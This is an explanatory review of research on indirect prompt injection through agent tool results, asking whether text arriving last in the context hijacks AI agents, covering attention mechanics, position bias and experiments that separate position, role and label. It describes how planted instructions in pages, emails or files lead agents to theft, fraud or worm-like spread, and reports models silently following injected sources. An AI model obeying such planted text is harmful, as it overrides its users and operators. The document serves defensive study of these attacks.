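# Prompt injection through tool results: does text that arrives last hijack AI agents?

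## How an agent reads its tools, and what an injection is

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model calls tools such as a web search, a file reader or an email client, reads what they return, and decides what to do next. In a prompt injection through tool results, an attacker puts an instruction into a web page, a file or an email, the agent fetches that text during ordinary work, and the model carries out the instruction as if the user had given it. The program adds each tool result to the end of everything the model has read so far, so the planted text comes after the user's request and often just before the model picks its next action. If a model gives extra weight to recent text, this order makes it more likely to follow the planted instruction.

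### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user types a request. The program around the model combines it with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, then sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the earlier text and sends everything to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

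The model only requests actions, and other software carries them out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes one version of this loop for developers. The model outputs a structured request, and the developer's code does the work, then sends the model the original messages, its last reply and a message with the tool results. The model therefore bases each decision on the whole history, called the agent's context, with the newest result at the end.

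Results go at the end partly because a result does not exist until the model has called the tool. Putting them there also saves computation. Providers keep the computation they have already done on a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, a technique called prompt caching. A result inserted higher up would break the match from that point on. Bolin points out that in Codex the old prompt is deliberately an exact prefix of the new one, and that with cache hits the computation needed to run the model grows linearly over a conversation rather than quadratically. The Codex team follows the same rule for settings. When a user changes the permissions halfway through a session, the program appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier one.

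The one regular exception is compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, so the distances between the original messages are lost.

### From messages to one row of tokens

Developers handle a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. Bolin explains that in OpenAI's interface, the role indicates how much weight the content should have, from most to least: system, developer, user, assistant. The system and developer messages carry the operator policy, the instructions of whoever deploys the agent. Developers also train models to respect such rankings, with mixed success.

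Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library for running open models, explains that a template turns the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Control tokens mark where each message starts and whose it is. These markers vary, even between two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. In many formats, the template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. The last few tokens before a decision therefore often come from the template, and a tool result that arrives last ends just before them.

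Vendors assign tool results different roles. Hugging Face's *Tool use* adds the result to the conversation history under a separate "tool" role. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has developers send it in a user-role message, inside a block labeled as a tool result. Developers can add text after that block, but text before it causes an error.

Some formats also restrict where a role can appear. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, encountered this restriction with Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight models whose template rejects any system message that does not come first. In a typical agent, the operator policy comes at the start in one role and the newest tool result comes near the end in another, so a comparison between them changes both role and position.

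### Indirect prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Both attacks are possible because trusted and untrusted text travel in the same channel. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it, because "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

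In the first attacks, the attacker was the user, typing into the chat box. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone other than the user. They named these attacks "indirect prompt injection", gave the first systematic account of them, and demonstrated them on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing Chat had a browser sidebar that could read the page a user was viewing, and instructions on the page steered the model even though the user couldn't see them.

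Greshake and colleagues grouped the attacks by how the injected text reaches the model. An attacker can leave text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick users into pasting it themselves. A small injection can also direct the model to fetch a larger one. The harms they list include data theft, fraud, and messages that spread from one mailbox to the next like a computer worm. They compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

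An indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, is an instruction that a third party has planted in content the agent reads while doing the user's task. The definition depends on who wrote the text and how it got into the agent's context, not on its position there.

### A worked example

Suppose a library runs an agent whose operator policy requires it to answer in English. A user asks it to read the March and April newsletters and list the events in them. This request is the task line. The agent opens the March newsletter, then the April one. Somebody has slipped a line into the April newsletter asking any assistant that reads it to answer in French. This injection is harmless, and it's easy to check whether it worked by seeing if the agent answers in French.

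The sizes below are illustrative but modest. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a widely used test environment for injections, included tasks with up to 7,000 tokens of data and 4,000 tokens of tool descriptions. At the moment the model starts to write its list, the library agent's context looks like this:

| Part of the context, in order | Role | Tokens | Tokens from its end to the decision |
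|---|---|---|---|
| Operator policy | system | 300 | 4,790 |
| Tool descriptions | system | 1,200 | 3,590 |
| Task line | user | 25 | 3,565 |
| Call for the March newsletter | assistant | 30 | 3,535 |
| March newsletter | tool | 1,500 | 2,035 |
| Call for the April newsletter | assistant | 30 | 2,005 |
| April newsletter, up to the planted line | tool | 1,600 | 405 |
| Planted line | tool | 15 | 390 |
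| Rest of the April newsletter | tool | 385 | 5 |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | assistant | 5 | 0 |

The task line is about nine times as far from the decision as the planted line, and the operator policy is about twelve times as far.

### Four meanings of "last"

Saying that the planted line "comes last" is ambiguous, because researchers have used "last", or a similar word, for at least four arrangements.

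A line can be last within its tool result. Debenedetti and colleagues measure an injection's position as M/N, where N is the length of the result in tokens and M is the token on which the injection ends. The planted line ends at token 1,615 of 2,000, so its ratio is 0.81. The ratio would be 1 if the line ended the newsletter. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scale of start, middle and end.

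Being at the end of a message is different from being in the last message of the context. If the planted line is at the foot of the March newsletter, its ratio is 1, but another message follows it and it is 2,020 tokens from the decision. If the line is at the top of the April newsletter, it is in the last message, but its ratio is close to 0 and it is 1,990 tokens from the decision. Each placement is "last" by only one of these measures, although the distances are almost the same.

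The last message also changes as the agent works. When the model decided to open the April newsletter, the end of the March newsletter was five tokens earlier in the context. Each tool result is the last message when it arrives, and an injection that fails at that point remains in the context for later decisions.

"Late" can instead mean a late step in the task. If the user had asked for a whole year of newsletters, April's might be the fourth of twelve results. That is an early step, but April's newsletter would still be the last message when the agent read it. A late step has more text and finished work before it than an early one, and the agent may never reach it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) varied the step by planting an injection in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. Guo and colleagues instead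 shuffled the order in which an agent read the same sources.

Finally, a line can come after the task line. In the plain loop every tool result does, so every injection has this property until the user writes again or the program repeats the request below the result. Laddha and colleagues ran seven experiments made up of short, harmless trials. In a trial, the model might get a different instruction from each of four sources (an operator, a user, a tool result and a saved note) on how to write the field names in a data file, and code checks which one it followed. In two of the experiments the task line moves among the other lines. In the other five it comes at the end, the reverse of the library example, so a tool result is never the last thing the model reads.

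These arrangements can have opposite effects. *ToolHazard* (2026), a study of simulated environments for attacking agents, varied two of them separately with the same type of attack. Injections succeeded more often when the agent met them at an earlier step, and when they were in a later field of the tool's response. Averaging those two findings into a single "recency effect" would obscure both.

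### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure injection attacks by their success rate, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues pair user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases. They score each case with code that checks the state of the mailbox, calendar or bank account afterwards.

An attack can fail because the model read the injection and did not act on it, or because the agent never opened the file. For questions about position the difference matters a great deal, since moving an injection often changes its chance of being read. Guo and colleagues therefore report a conditional attack success rate, the probability of success at a given location among runs in which the agent read the injection. They establish the reading by checking that the planted text appears word for word in what the agent retrieved. Since an unread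 injection cannot succeed, the two measures are linked:

attack success rate = chance that the agent reads the injection × conditional attack success rate

Rashidi's counts show how much an injection's success rate can change when runs in which the agent never read it are excluded. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, an injection in the first tool's output succeeded in 12 of 20 runs (60%), and one in the second tool's output succeeded in 4 of 20 (20%). But the agent never reached the tool call that returned the injection in 2 of the first set of runs and 13 of the second. Among the runs that did reach it, the rates are 12 of 18 (67%) and 4 of 7 (57%). Most of the fall came from runs in which the agent never read the injection, and seven runs are too few to tell whether the remaining gap is real.

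The runs that remain after conditioning are not a random sample, because tasks that lead an agent to make a second call may differ from tasks that do not. The sample can also be very small. In the coding tests of Guo and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, so its conditional rates for those files are based on a handful of cases.

Both measures count only completed actions, so they can miss injections that influenced the agent without succeeding. In the tool-use tests of Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o had tried the planted action and botched it in 18% of the cases where it read an injection and the attack failed. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often cannot carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has influenced them. Trials like those of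 Laddha and colleagues have less of this problem, because following an instruction there only requires choosing a tool or format.

### Position, or what comes with it

The design and training of language models give reasons to suspect that trailing position, the place at the end of the context just before the decision, itself raises the chance that an injection hijacks an agent. A high success rate for injections in tool results cannot show whether position is responsible, because a tool result also has a different role from the user's request, sits in its own message and comes from a particular kind of place, or surface. Surface alone can make a large difference. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 followed the same planted instruction 2.6 times as often, on average, in a README or TODO file as in a code or data file.

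A fair test of position would change only where the injected line appears, keeping its wording, role and surface the same, and would count only runs in which the agent read it. Even a clear result would not explain why position matters. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), which measured how models internally represent who is speaking, reports that a text's position can serve as a cue to its role. An injection near the end might then succeed because the model treats it as text from someone with more authority.

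## Why a language model might favour the most recent text

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each new token from the last position in its context. The operator policy, the user's request and every tool result can affect that token only through what the network carries forward to the last position. Recent text could have more influence because the network carries it forward more easily, or because the model learned to rely on it during training.

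### From the last position to the next token

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, and a second step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and it uses these probabilities to pick the next token. It then adds that token to the end of the context, and the token's position becomes the final one for the next round.

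Attention works by matching. The final position has a query vector, q. Each position j, up to and including the last, has a key vector, kⱼ, and the model scores how well the two match:

score of token j = (q · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the dot product q · kⱼ is large when they point the same way. A function called the softmax turns the scores, also known as logits, into weights that add up to 1:

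weight of token j = exp(score of token j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far

Each position also has a value vector, which holds the information to pass on. The layer averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the vector at the final position. Many units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. Because the softmax is exponential, a token whose logit is one higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The two formulas don't include position, so two tokens with the same key get the same weight wherever they are in the text.

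Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, traced this matching in two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. They showed each model four sentences labeled "foo" or "bar" and asked for the label of a fifth. Switching off 12 attention heads, about 1% of the total, cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. In their account, these heads compare the query at the last position with the keys at the four labels and pass on the labels that match best. Models in such tests tend to copy the labels of the most recent examples. Removing position information from the 12 heads reduced that bias by only 17%, so most of it must come from elsewhere in the network.

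### A penalty for distance

Word order matters in language, so designers usually add information about position to the matching. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi, the simplest method to analyse. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score, equal to the distance between the two tokens times a fixed slope that differs for each head. In a model with eight heads, the slope halves from one head to the next, from 1/2 down to 1/256.

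If two tokens match the query equally well but one is 512 tokens farther away, the head with slope 1/256 lowers the farther token's score by 512/256 = 2 logits. The nearer token then gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight. In the head with slope 1/2, four extra tokens of distance have the same effect.

In the library example, the planted line is 3,175 tokens closer to the decision than the task line. Even in the head that penalises distance least, this gives the planted line a 12.4-logit advantage, which multiplies its attention weight relative to the task line by about 240,000. Having the model write out its reasoning first would not change this ratio, because both lines would end up the same number of tokens farther from the decision. An agent that depended on one layer of this kind would lose track of its task after a few pages of tool results.

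### Position encodings in current models

Few current models use such a penalty. By 2024 the most common choice was rotary position encoding (RoPE), used in models such as Llama 3 and Gemma. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, a full circle about every six tokens, and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Over the 3,175 tokens of the library example, the slowest pair turns by 18 degrees, which lowers the score of a perfectly aligned pair by 5% but can raise the score of a misaligned one.

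*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) argues against many engineers' belief that RoPE works because it makes attention fade with distance. The paper proves that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest weight at exactly that distance. With random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance, so it does not fall as distance grows. RoPE rotates pairs of dimensions at different speeds. In Gemma 7B, a few heads used the fast pairs to pick out the previous token, while most of the model relied on the slow pairs, which are barely affected by distance.

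Newer open-weight models have moved further from a single rule. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) describes a shift to hybrid models, which combine several kinds of attention. Gemma 4 mixes full attention with sliding-window layers, in which each position can draw only on the tokens just before it. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K3 mix in linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The layers that still cover the whole context have been losing their position encoding. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) traces this change from RoPE, to a version that leaves the slowest pairs unrotated, to no position encoding in Kimi K3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on another leading open model, describes RoPE on only part of each vector,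 plus a sliding-window branch for nearby text.

These designs still favour nearby text in some layers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS uses a window of 128 tokens. In a layer with that window, the final position in the library example could attend directly to the template's marker and the last 120 or so tokens of the April newsletter, but not to the planted line or the task line. Information from those two lines would have to reach it through full-attention layers, or in several steps through positions in between.

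Dawes and colleagues found that the local layers also affect the full-attention ones. Neighbouring positions average over nearly the same window, so their vectors become similar, and full-attention layers can use that similarity as a sign of closeness. In models of 120 and 350 million parameters, they saw this recency bias before training and found that it strengthened during training. In the untrained networks, the bias levelled off beyond the window, which suggests that it favours roughly the last hundred tokens rather than declining steadily across thousands.

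Earlier text can also fade in recurrent layers. Mamba is a model built on a running state, and *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) attributes its better recall of recent items to the exponential decay of that state. In the gated linear attention of newer hybrid models, the rate of decay depends on the text, so two injections equally far back can fade by different amounts.

### Why early text has an advantage too

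Each position in these models can use information only from itself and earlier positions, which is called causal masking. This restriction gives early text an advantage, because an early token can influence the final position through many more paths than a late one.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) analyses the case where every position attends equally to itself and everything before it, as an untrained network roughly does. With one layer, all tokens have equal influence on the final position. With two, the final position averages the first layer's outputs, which are themselves averages, and an early token is included in nearly all of them. A token's influence is then proportional to ln(1/x), where x is its position as a fraction of the context length. In the library example, the task line is 30% of the way through the context and the planted line 92%, so each token of the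 task line has about 15 times the influence of a token in the planted line. More layers make the curve steeper.

Causal masking can even reverse the effect of a distance penalty. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the two together. Because the ALiBi penalty is linear, a route through several intermediate tokens carries the same total penalty as one long jump, and a distant token has many more such routes. According to the paper's formula, influence peaks at a distance of t/(eᵐ − 1), where m is the slope and t is the number of layers after the first. In a 32-layer network with slope 1/2, the peak is about 48 tokens back. With slope 1/256, it is nearly 8,000 tokens back, farther than the whole library context, so the head that favoured the planted line by a factor of 240,000 in one layer would then favour the operator policy. The formula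 holds only up to constant factors, and real models mix many slopes, but it shows that a single layer's bias can be the opposite of the whole network's.

The formula also leaves out residual connections, which copy each position's vector to the next layer and add the attention output to it. They restore recent text's advantage, which in Chowdhury's theory is a spike on the very last token. In an agent, that token usually belongs to the template's marker, not the tool result. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network had the predicted U-shape, with high influence at the start, a spike at the end and little in between. Removing RoPE made almost no difference. The pretrained version kept the U-shape, but the advantage at the end also covered nearby earlier tokens.

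In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine these opposing effects in one theory. Causal masking shifts influence towards the start of the text, while residual connections and any encoding that favours nearby tokens shift it towards the end. They measured influence in ten pretrained models of up to 176 billion parameters, using gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each input token would alter the prediction. Many of the influence profiles were U-shaped, with peaks at the start and end, and the theory matched them far better than versions without residual connections. The main tests used ordinary web text only 256 tokens long, and the researchers leave the link between influence and task performance for later work.

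Attention sinks add to the weight on early text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes them as positions, often the first token or a special token, that receive very large attention weights regardless of their meaning. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so when no token is useful to the head, the excess weight goes somewhere harmless. DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator, so the weights on tokens can add up to less than 1. A sink on the first token therefore does not mean that the model attends closely to the operator policy that follows it.

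### Which end models favour in practice

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which held the answer. Models did best when that document came first or last. GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), in which Li, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models with 20 documents per question. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still did better when the answer was near the start or end than in the middle, but the difference was small.

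Letting the model reason before answering made its accuracy depend even less on position. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In about two thirds of them, the reasoning helped by reconciling conflicting documents or picking out the most relevant one. These tests measure whether a model can find a fact, but a model could easily find both the task line and the planted line and still favour the later one when they conflict.

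When language models choose among options, they usually favour those near the start. Guo and Vosoughi (2024), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on eight tasks, such as choosing a label from a shuffled list or summarizing several news articles. They counted a primacy effect when the first third of the list drew more than 40% of the choices, and found one in 73 of the 104 model-task combinations. Recency effects were weaker. They were clearest in summaries of five articles and fell below the threshold with 20. GPT-4 showed no position effect in the label tasks.

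Two other studies found primacy more consistently than recency. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) asked Pythia models to recall items from a list of 20 facts. All the models remembered the early facts better, but only some showed a recency effect, and this effect could differ between two trained versions of the same model. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 consistently favoured earlier text, though the bias was more than five times as large in some conditions as in others.

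This evidence doesn't support a general rule that models favour the last text. But the items in these lists had equal status within one prompt, whereas an injection arrives in a new message after the request.

### Habits from training

Training can create a preference for recent text that the architecture alone would not. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the label of a matching item among eight. Accuracy formed a U-shape, higher at both ends than in the middle, when the match was always first or last in the training data and the network had a position encoding. No U-shape appeared when the match was equally likely to be anywhere. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, similarly suggest that models favour recent text because their training data mostly calls for recent information. They attribute primacy, the preference for early text,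 largely to processing text strictly in order, because T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not show it on the same recall task.

The right reply in a conversation often depends on the most recent text. If a user asks about Paris and then about Rome, the reply should be about Rome. Later text also often corrects earlier text, as when someone books a table for Thursday and then changes it to Friday. Codex appends a message when permissions change, which works only if the model treats the later message as overriding the earlier one. An agent also has to base its next step on the newest tool result. A model trained on many such examples could learn to act on the latest message, which would make it more likely to follow an injection in a tool result.

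An experiment by Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gives this account some support. They asked models to write something that met seven requirements, such as length, language and format. The requirements came either in one message or one per turn, with the model revising its answer each time. Models generally did better when the hardest requirements came first.

The reverse order, easiest first, gives better evidence about recency. When Llama 3 8B got all the requirements in one message in that order, it met 81% of those about content, which were among the easiest and so tended to come early. When the requirements were spread over several turns, it met only 17% of the content ones. The share of length requirements it met, which were among the hardest and so usually came late, rose from 28% to 63%. Over several turns, then, the model followed recent requirements more often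 than early ones. However, all the requirements came from the user, and none contradicted the others. Distance could also explain the result, because the model's own drafts pushed the early requirements farther back.

### Three predictions

If a model favours recent text because it is closer to the end of the context, an injection's success rate should rise smoothly as it moves towards the end, regardless of message boundaries. If the cause is a habit of answering the latest message, the success rate should jump when the injection enters the last message and stay level within it. If a model reliably ranks roles, it should follow the user over a tool result wherever the injection appears, so position should have no effect once the role is fixed.

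Three placements of the planted line in the library example separate these predictions:

| Planted line | Tokens to the decision | Distance | Turn-taking | Reliable role ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot of the March newsletter | 2,020 | Weak | Weak | No effect |
| Top of the April newsletter | 1,990 | Almost the same | Much stronger | No effect |
| Foot of the April newsletter | 5 | Much stronger | Same as at the top | No effect |

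The first two placements are only 30 tokens apart. At a slope of 1/256, that changes the weight by a factor of 1.12, so distance could not easily explain a large difference between them.

It would not prove the turn-taking account, however. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, and the influence on the final position spiked at the joins in the pretrained Qwen2 model but not in the untrained network. A model can therefore respond to a change of subject as well as to a new message. A careful test would compare a marked boundary with an unmarked join between the same two texts.

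The third prediction assumes that the model correctly identifies which role a line belongs to. If position is itself a cue to role, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports, position would affect even a model that ranks roles perfectly.

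## Experiments that separate position from role and label

Testing these predictions means moving an instruction without rewording it. Laddha and colleagues did this with a benchmark called WhoWins. They varied each instruction's order, its role, the label naming its source, and whether it shared a message with the line it conflicted with.

### How a WhoWins trial works

The benchmark has 1,080 scenarios. Each sets a task and gives up to five conflicting instructions, so no single reply can satisfy them all. The instructions differ on which tool to call first, where to save a file, how to format an output, in what order to run three steps, or whether to carry out a restricted action. Agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios under a rule that no option could be obviously the most sensible, and the researchers reviewed them. A reply should therefore show which source the model followed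 rather than which option it thought best.

The instructions come from five sources. The operator policy and a repository configuration share the system message, or the developer message on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The user's instruction is a plain user message. The tool result is the output of a tool that reads configuration. A saved note from an earlier session, labeled as such, arrives in the user role. The task line is separate from all five.

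In one trial, each source specifies a different style of field name for some account data. The model reads the operator policy and the repository configuration first, then the user's instruction, the tool result, the task line and the saved note. The style in the tool result is capitals joined by underscores. Qwen3-8B called the configuration tool again and then wrote the names in capitals, as the tool result specified. The repeated call returned the same line, so the tool's instruction was the latest one in the context when the model answered. A model that can call tools can therefore change the order of what it reads, even in a controlled trial.

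Laddha and colleagues ran 14 open-weight models from three families, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They tested the Qwen models with and without a reasoning step before the answer, while gpt-oss always reasons. In total, they tested 26 configurations and scored 1,887,356 replies. Their win rates count only decided replies, in which the model followed an instruction from exactly one source. The table gives the lowest and highest rates in each family.

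| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later line wins among user, tool and note messages | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| User's line beats the tool result, both orders pooled | 53–73% | 60–79% | 69–77% |
| Operator policy wins when sent first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
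| Policy's gain from coming after its rival, in points | 20–48 | Not possible | 12–20 |

The researchers explored the Qwen 3 results first and wrote down their findings before measuring the other two families. They looked for further patterns in one half of the scenarios and tested them on the other half.

### One message or two

The first two rows of the table come from an experiment in which the user's line conflicts with the saved note. The two lines are either in the same message as the task, separated by line breaks, or in separate messages before it. Each line comes first equally often, so the order favors neither source.

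Models followed the first line in 72 to 95% of decided replies when the lines were in one message, but in only 23 to 63% when they were in separate messages. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning followed the first line 86% of the time in one message and 25% of the time in two. The drop appeared in all 26 configurations, in both halves of the scenarios.

The marked boundary itself must contribute to this reversal, because neither distance nor a change of subject explains it. Splitting the message adds only a few marker tokens between the lines, so a preference for nearby text should give the second line a similar small advantage in both layouts. The change of subject is also the same in both, because the same two texts follow each other.

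The turn-taking account correctly predicts that a message boundary matters. It also predicts that position within a message should not matter, but there the model followed the first line far more often than the second. When the lines were in separate messages, neither was in the last one, because the task came after them. The model would therefore need a broader habit than answering the latest message. It would have to treat a later message as an update to an earlier one, but give priority to the first of two rules in the same message. The same primacy effect appeared when the operator policy and the repository configuration conflicted within the system message, where the model followed the second line only 11 to 36% of the time.

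This primacy effect concerns two conflicting lines in the same message. An injection usually conflicts with a request in a different message, so the result does not imply that an injection works best at the top of a tool result.

### Later messages and the task line

Another experiment put the user's line, the tool result and the saved note in separate messages, in every order. Moving a line from first to second place raised its average win rate from 11–31% to 69–89% on Qwen 3, but only from 42–49% to 51–58% on gpt-oss. For the larger gpt-oss model, the win rates could not be distinguished from an even split.

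The effect persisted in larger models. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen 3 model favored the later line 79% of the time, and the largest did so 89% of the time. Reasoning reduced the later line's advantage at 4 of the 12 Qwen sizes and increased it at none.

The position of the task line also mattered. On Qwen 3, the later line won 74 to 96% of the time when it came after the task line, but 54 to 75% when both lines came before it. The advantage also shrank in all but one of the Qwen 3.5 configurations, while the gpt-oss results were too uncertain to show whether it did. A simple distance penalty would not produce this difference, because a task line placed after both instructions adds the same distance to each. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may read a line after the task as a correction to it. In an ordinary agent, tool results arrive after the user's request, the arrangement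 that gave later text its greatest advantage.

No model reliably followed the user over the tool in both orders, as it would if it consistently ranked instructions by role. In every configuration, models followed the tool result in at least 21% of its decided conflicts with the user, and in some Qwen 3 configurations the share was close to half. The user's lead may not come entirely from authority, because even with no conflicting instruction present, models carried out a user's line more often than the same line from a tool, by up to 25 percentage points.

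Some of these models can apply a ranking when the prompt states it explicitly. In a separate test, each line had a priority number, and the system message said that lower numbers take precedence. Among replies that chose one of the two options, the gpt-oss models followed this rule in 92% and 94%, and Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning did so in 99%. The smallest Qwen models without reasoning did barely better than chance. When replies that chose neither option were counted as failures, the best rate fell to 87%.

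### Moving the operator policy

When the operator policy was sent first, it lost most of its conflicts on every Qwen model but won most of them on gpt-oss. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, which may explain the difference. But the gpt-oss rates exclude many replies in which the model took no action, often because it asked for missing content. If those replies count as losses, the policy's win rate falls from 76% to 51% on the larger gpt-oss model and from 63% to 35% on the smaller one.

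The researchers then sent the policy after the competing line but still before the task. The policy's win rate rose to 88% on both gpt-oss models. On Qwen 3 it rose by 20 to 48 points, to between 33% and 69%. They could not run this test on Qwen 3.5 because of its template.

A fixed ranking of roles does not predict these gains, since the policy had the same role in both positions. Distance alone does not explain the gpt-oss results either. When the researchers sent gpt-oss the same policy text as a labelled user message, moving it after its rival lowered its win rate by 2 to 16 points. The policy benefited from coming later only when it had the developer role. The effect of position on gpt-oss depends on role, so an injection in a tool result may not get the same benefit from a late position as an operator policy does.

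In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy sent first won less often in the real system or developer role than as labelled user text, by 6 to 49 points across all 26 configurations. The role itself may not be the cause, because the chat templates also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer turn, next to the policy. The drop did not appear in any configuration for formatting tasks, which offered no task tools. On gpt-oss, the developer role raised the policy's win rate by 11 to 26 points in the other kinds of task.

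In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as writing in JSON or in plain prose. In one condition, the system message held one instruction and the user message held the other. In the control, a single user message held both. The system instruction won more often than the first instruction in the control by 20 points on gpt-oss-20b and by 45 on Gemma 4 31B, but less often by 29 on Llama 3.1 8B.

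The researchers call Llama's pattern "anti-hierarchy". However, moving an instruction into the system message also separates it from the competing instruction, and WhoWins found that the first line lost 20 to 61 points from separation alone when both lines stayed in the user role. WhoWins did not test Llama, but the system role could be helping that model, only by less than the message boundary hurts it. The result for Gemma 3 27B supports this caution. Its template has no system role and puts the system text in the user's turn, and the two conditions differed by only 2 points.

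### Longer text and unmentioned conflicts

Most WhoWins instructions are single lines, while a real agent reads whole documents. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues placed each instruction in the middle of an ordinary operator prompt of about 200 words, user request, repository file or page of saved notes. They compared these trials with trials that used the same instructions without surrounding text.

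With the longer text, the later line won more than half of its conflicts in 25 of the 26 configurations. Its win rate on the two gpt-oss models rose by 10 to 12 points, to 61 and 67%, so the almost even results with bare lines may understate the recency effect in practice. On the same models, the win rate of an operator policy sent first fell from 85 to 70% on the larger and from 76 to 46% on the smaller. It fell even more on the largest Qwen 3.5 model, run without reasoning, from 47 to 15%.

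Across all configurations, surrounding text strengthened the recency effect in ten and weakened it in six. The surrounding text added both length and unrelated sentences, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. In a separate test of prompts with 2 to 12 instructions, the number of instructions had no consistent effect.

Replies rarely mentioned that the model had ignored an instruction. In conflicts between two sources, at most 2.92% of decided replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict or hedged. In one exception, Qwen3.5-27B listed all five competing instructions and chose the user's as "the most immediate and explicit instruction given in the current turn". The researchers searched the answers for fixed phrases and did not read the reasoning, so they may have missed some cases. Still, a user would usually have to tell from the result that the agent had followed the wrong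 source.

### How much position explains

To estimate how much of the outcome depends on order, Laddha and colleagues used conflicts between two sources to predict conflicts among three and five. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0% is a uniform guess and 100% is the best possible prediction from the sources and their order alone. Predictions based only on the order of the lines scored 50 to 62% on Qwen 3, 5 to 50% on Qwen 3.5 and 1 to 27% on gpt-oss.

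Including whether each line came before or after the task improved the predictions in all 26 configurations. Adding a separate strength for each source, such as the user or the tool, improved them in 15. Order strongly influences Qwen 3 and has a much smaller effect on gpt-oss. The results don't show that training alone causes this difference, because the two families also use different chat formats and only two of the models are from the gpt-oss family.

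The researchers also tested cases where several sources asked for the same thing. The option backed by more sources won at most 7 percentage points more often than the sum of those sources' separate chances predicted. Repeating an instruction in several places made it more likely to win, but agreement between sources added little beyond that.

### Changing only the label

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a statement's position in the prompt fixed and changes only the written label describing its source. The researchers built 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next tool call, such as exchanging a customer's items. They added one statement to each prompt and labeled its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. The prompt also included a policy on which sources could determine the action.

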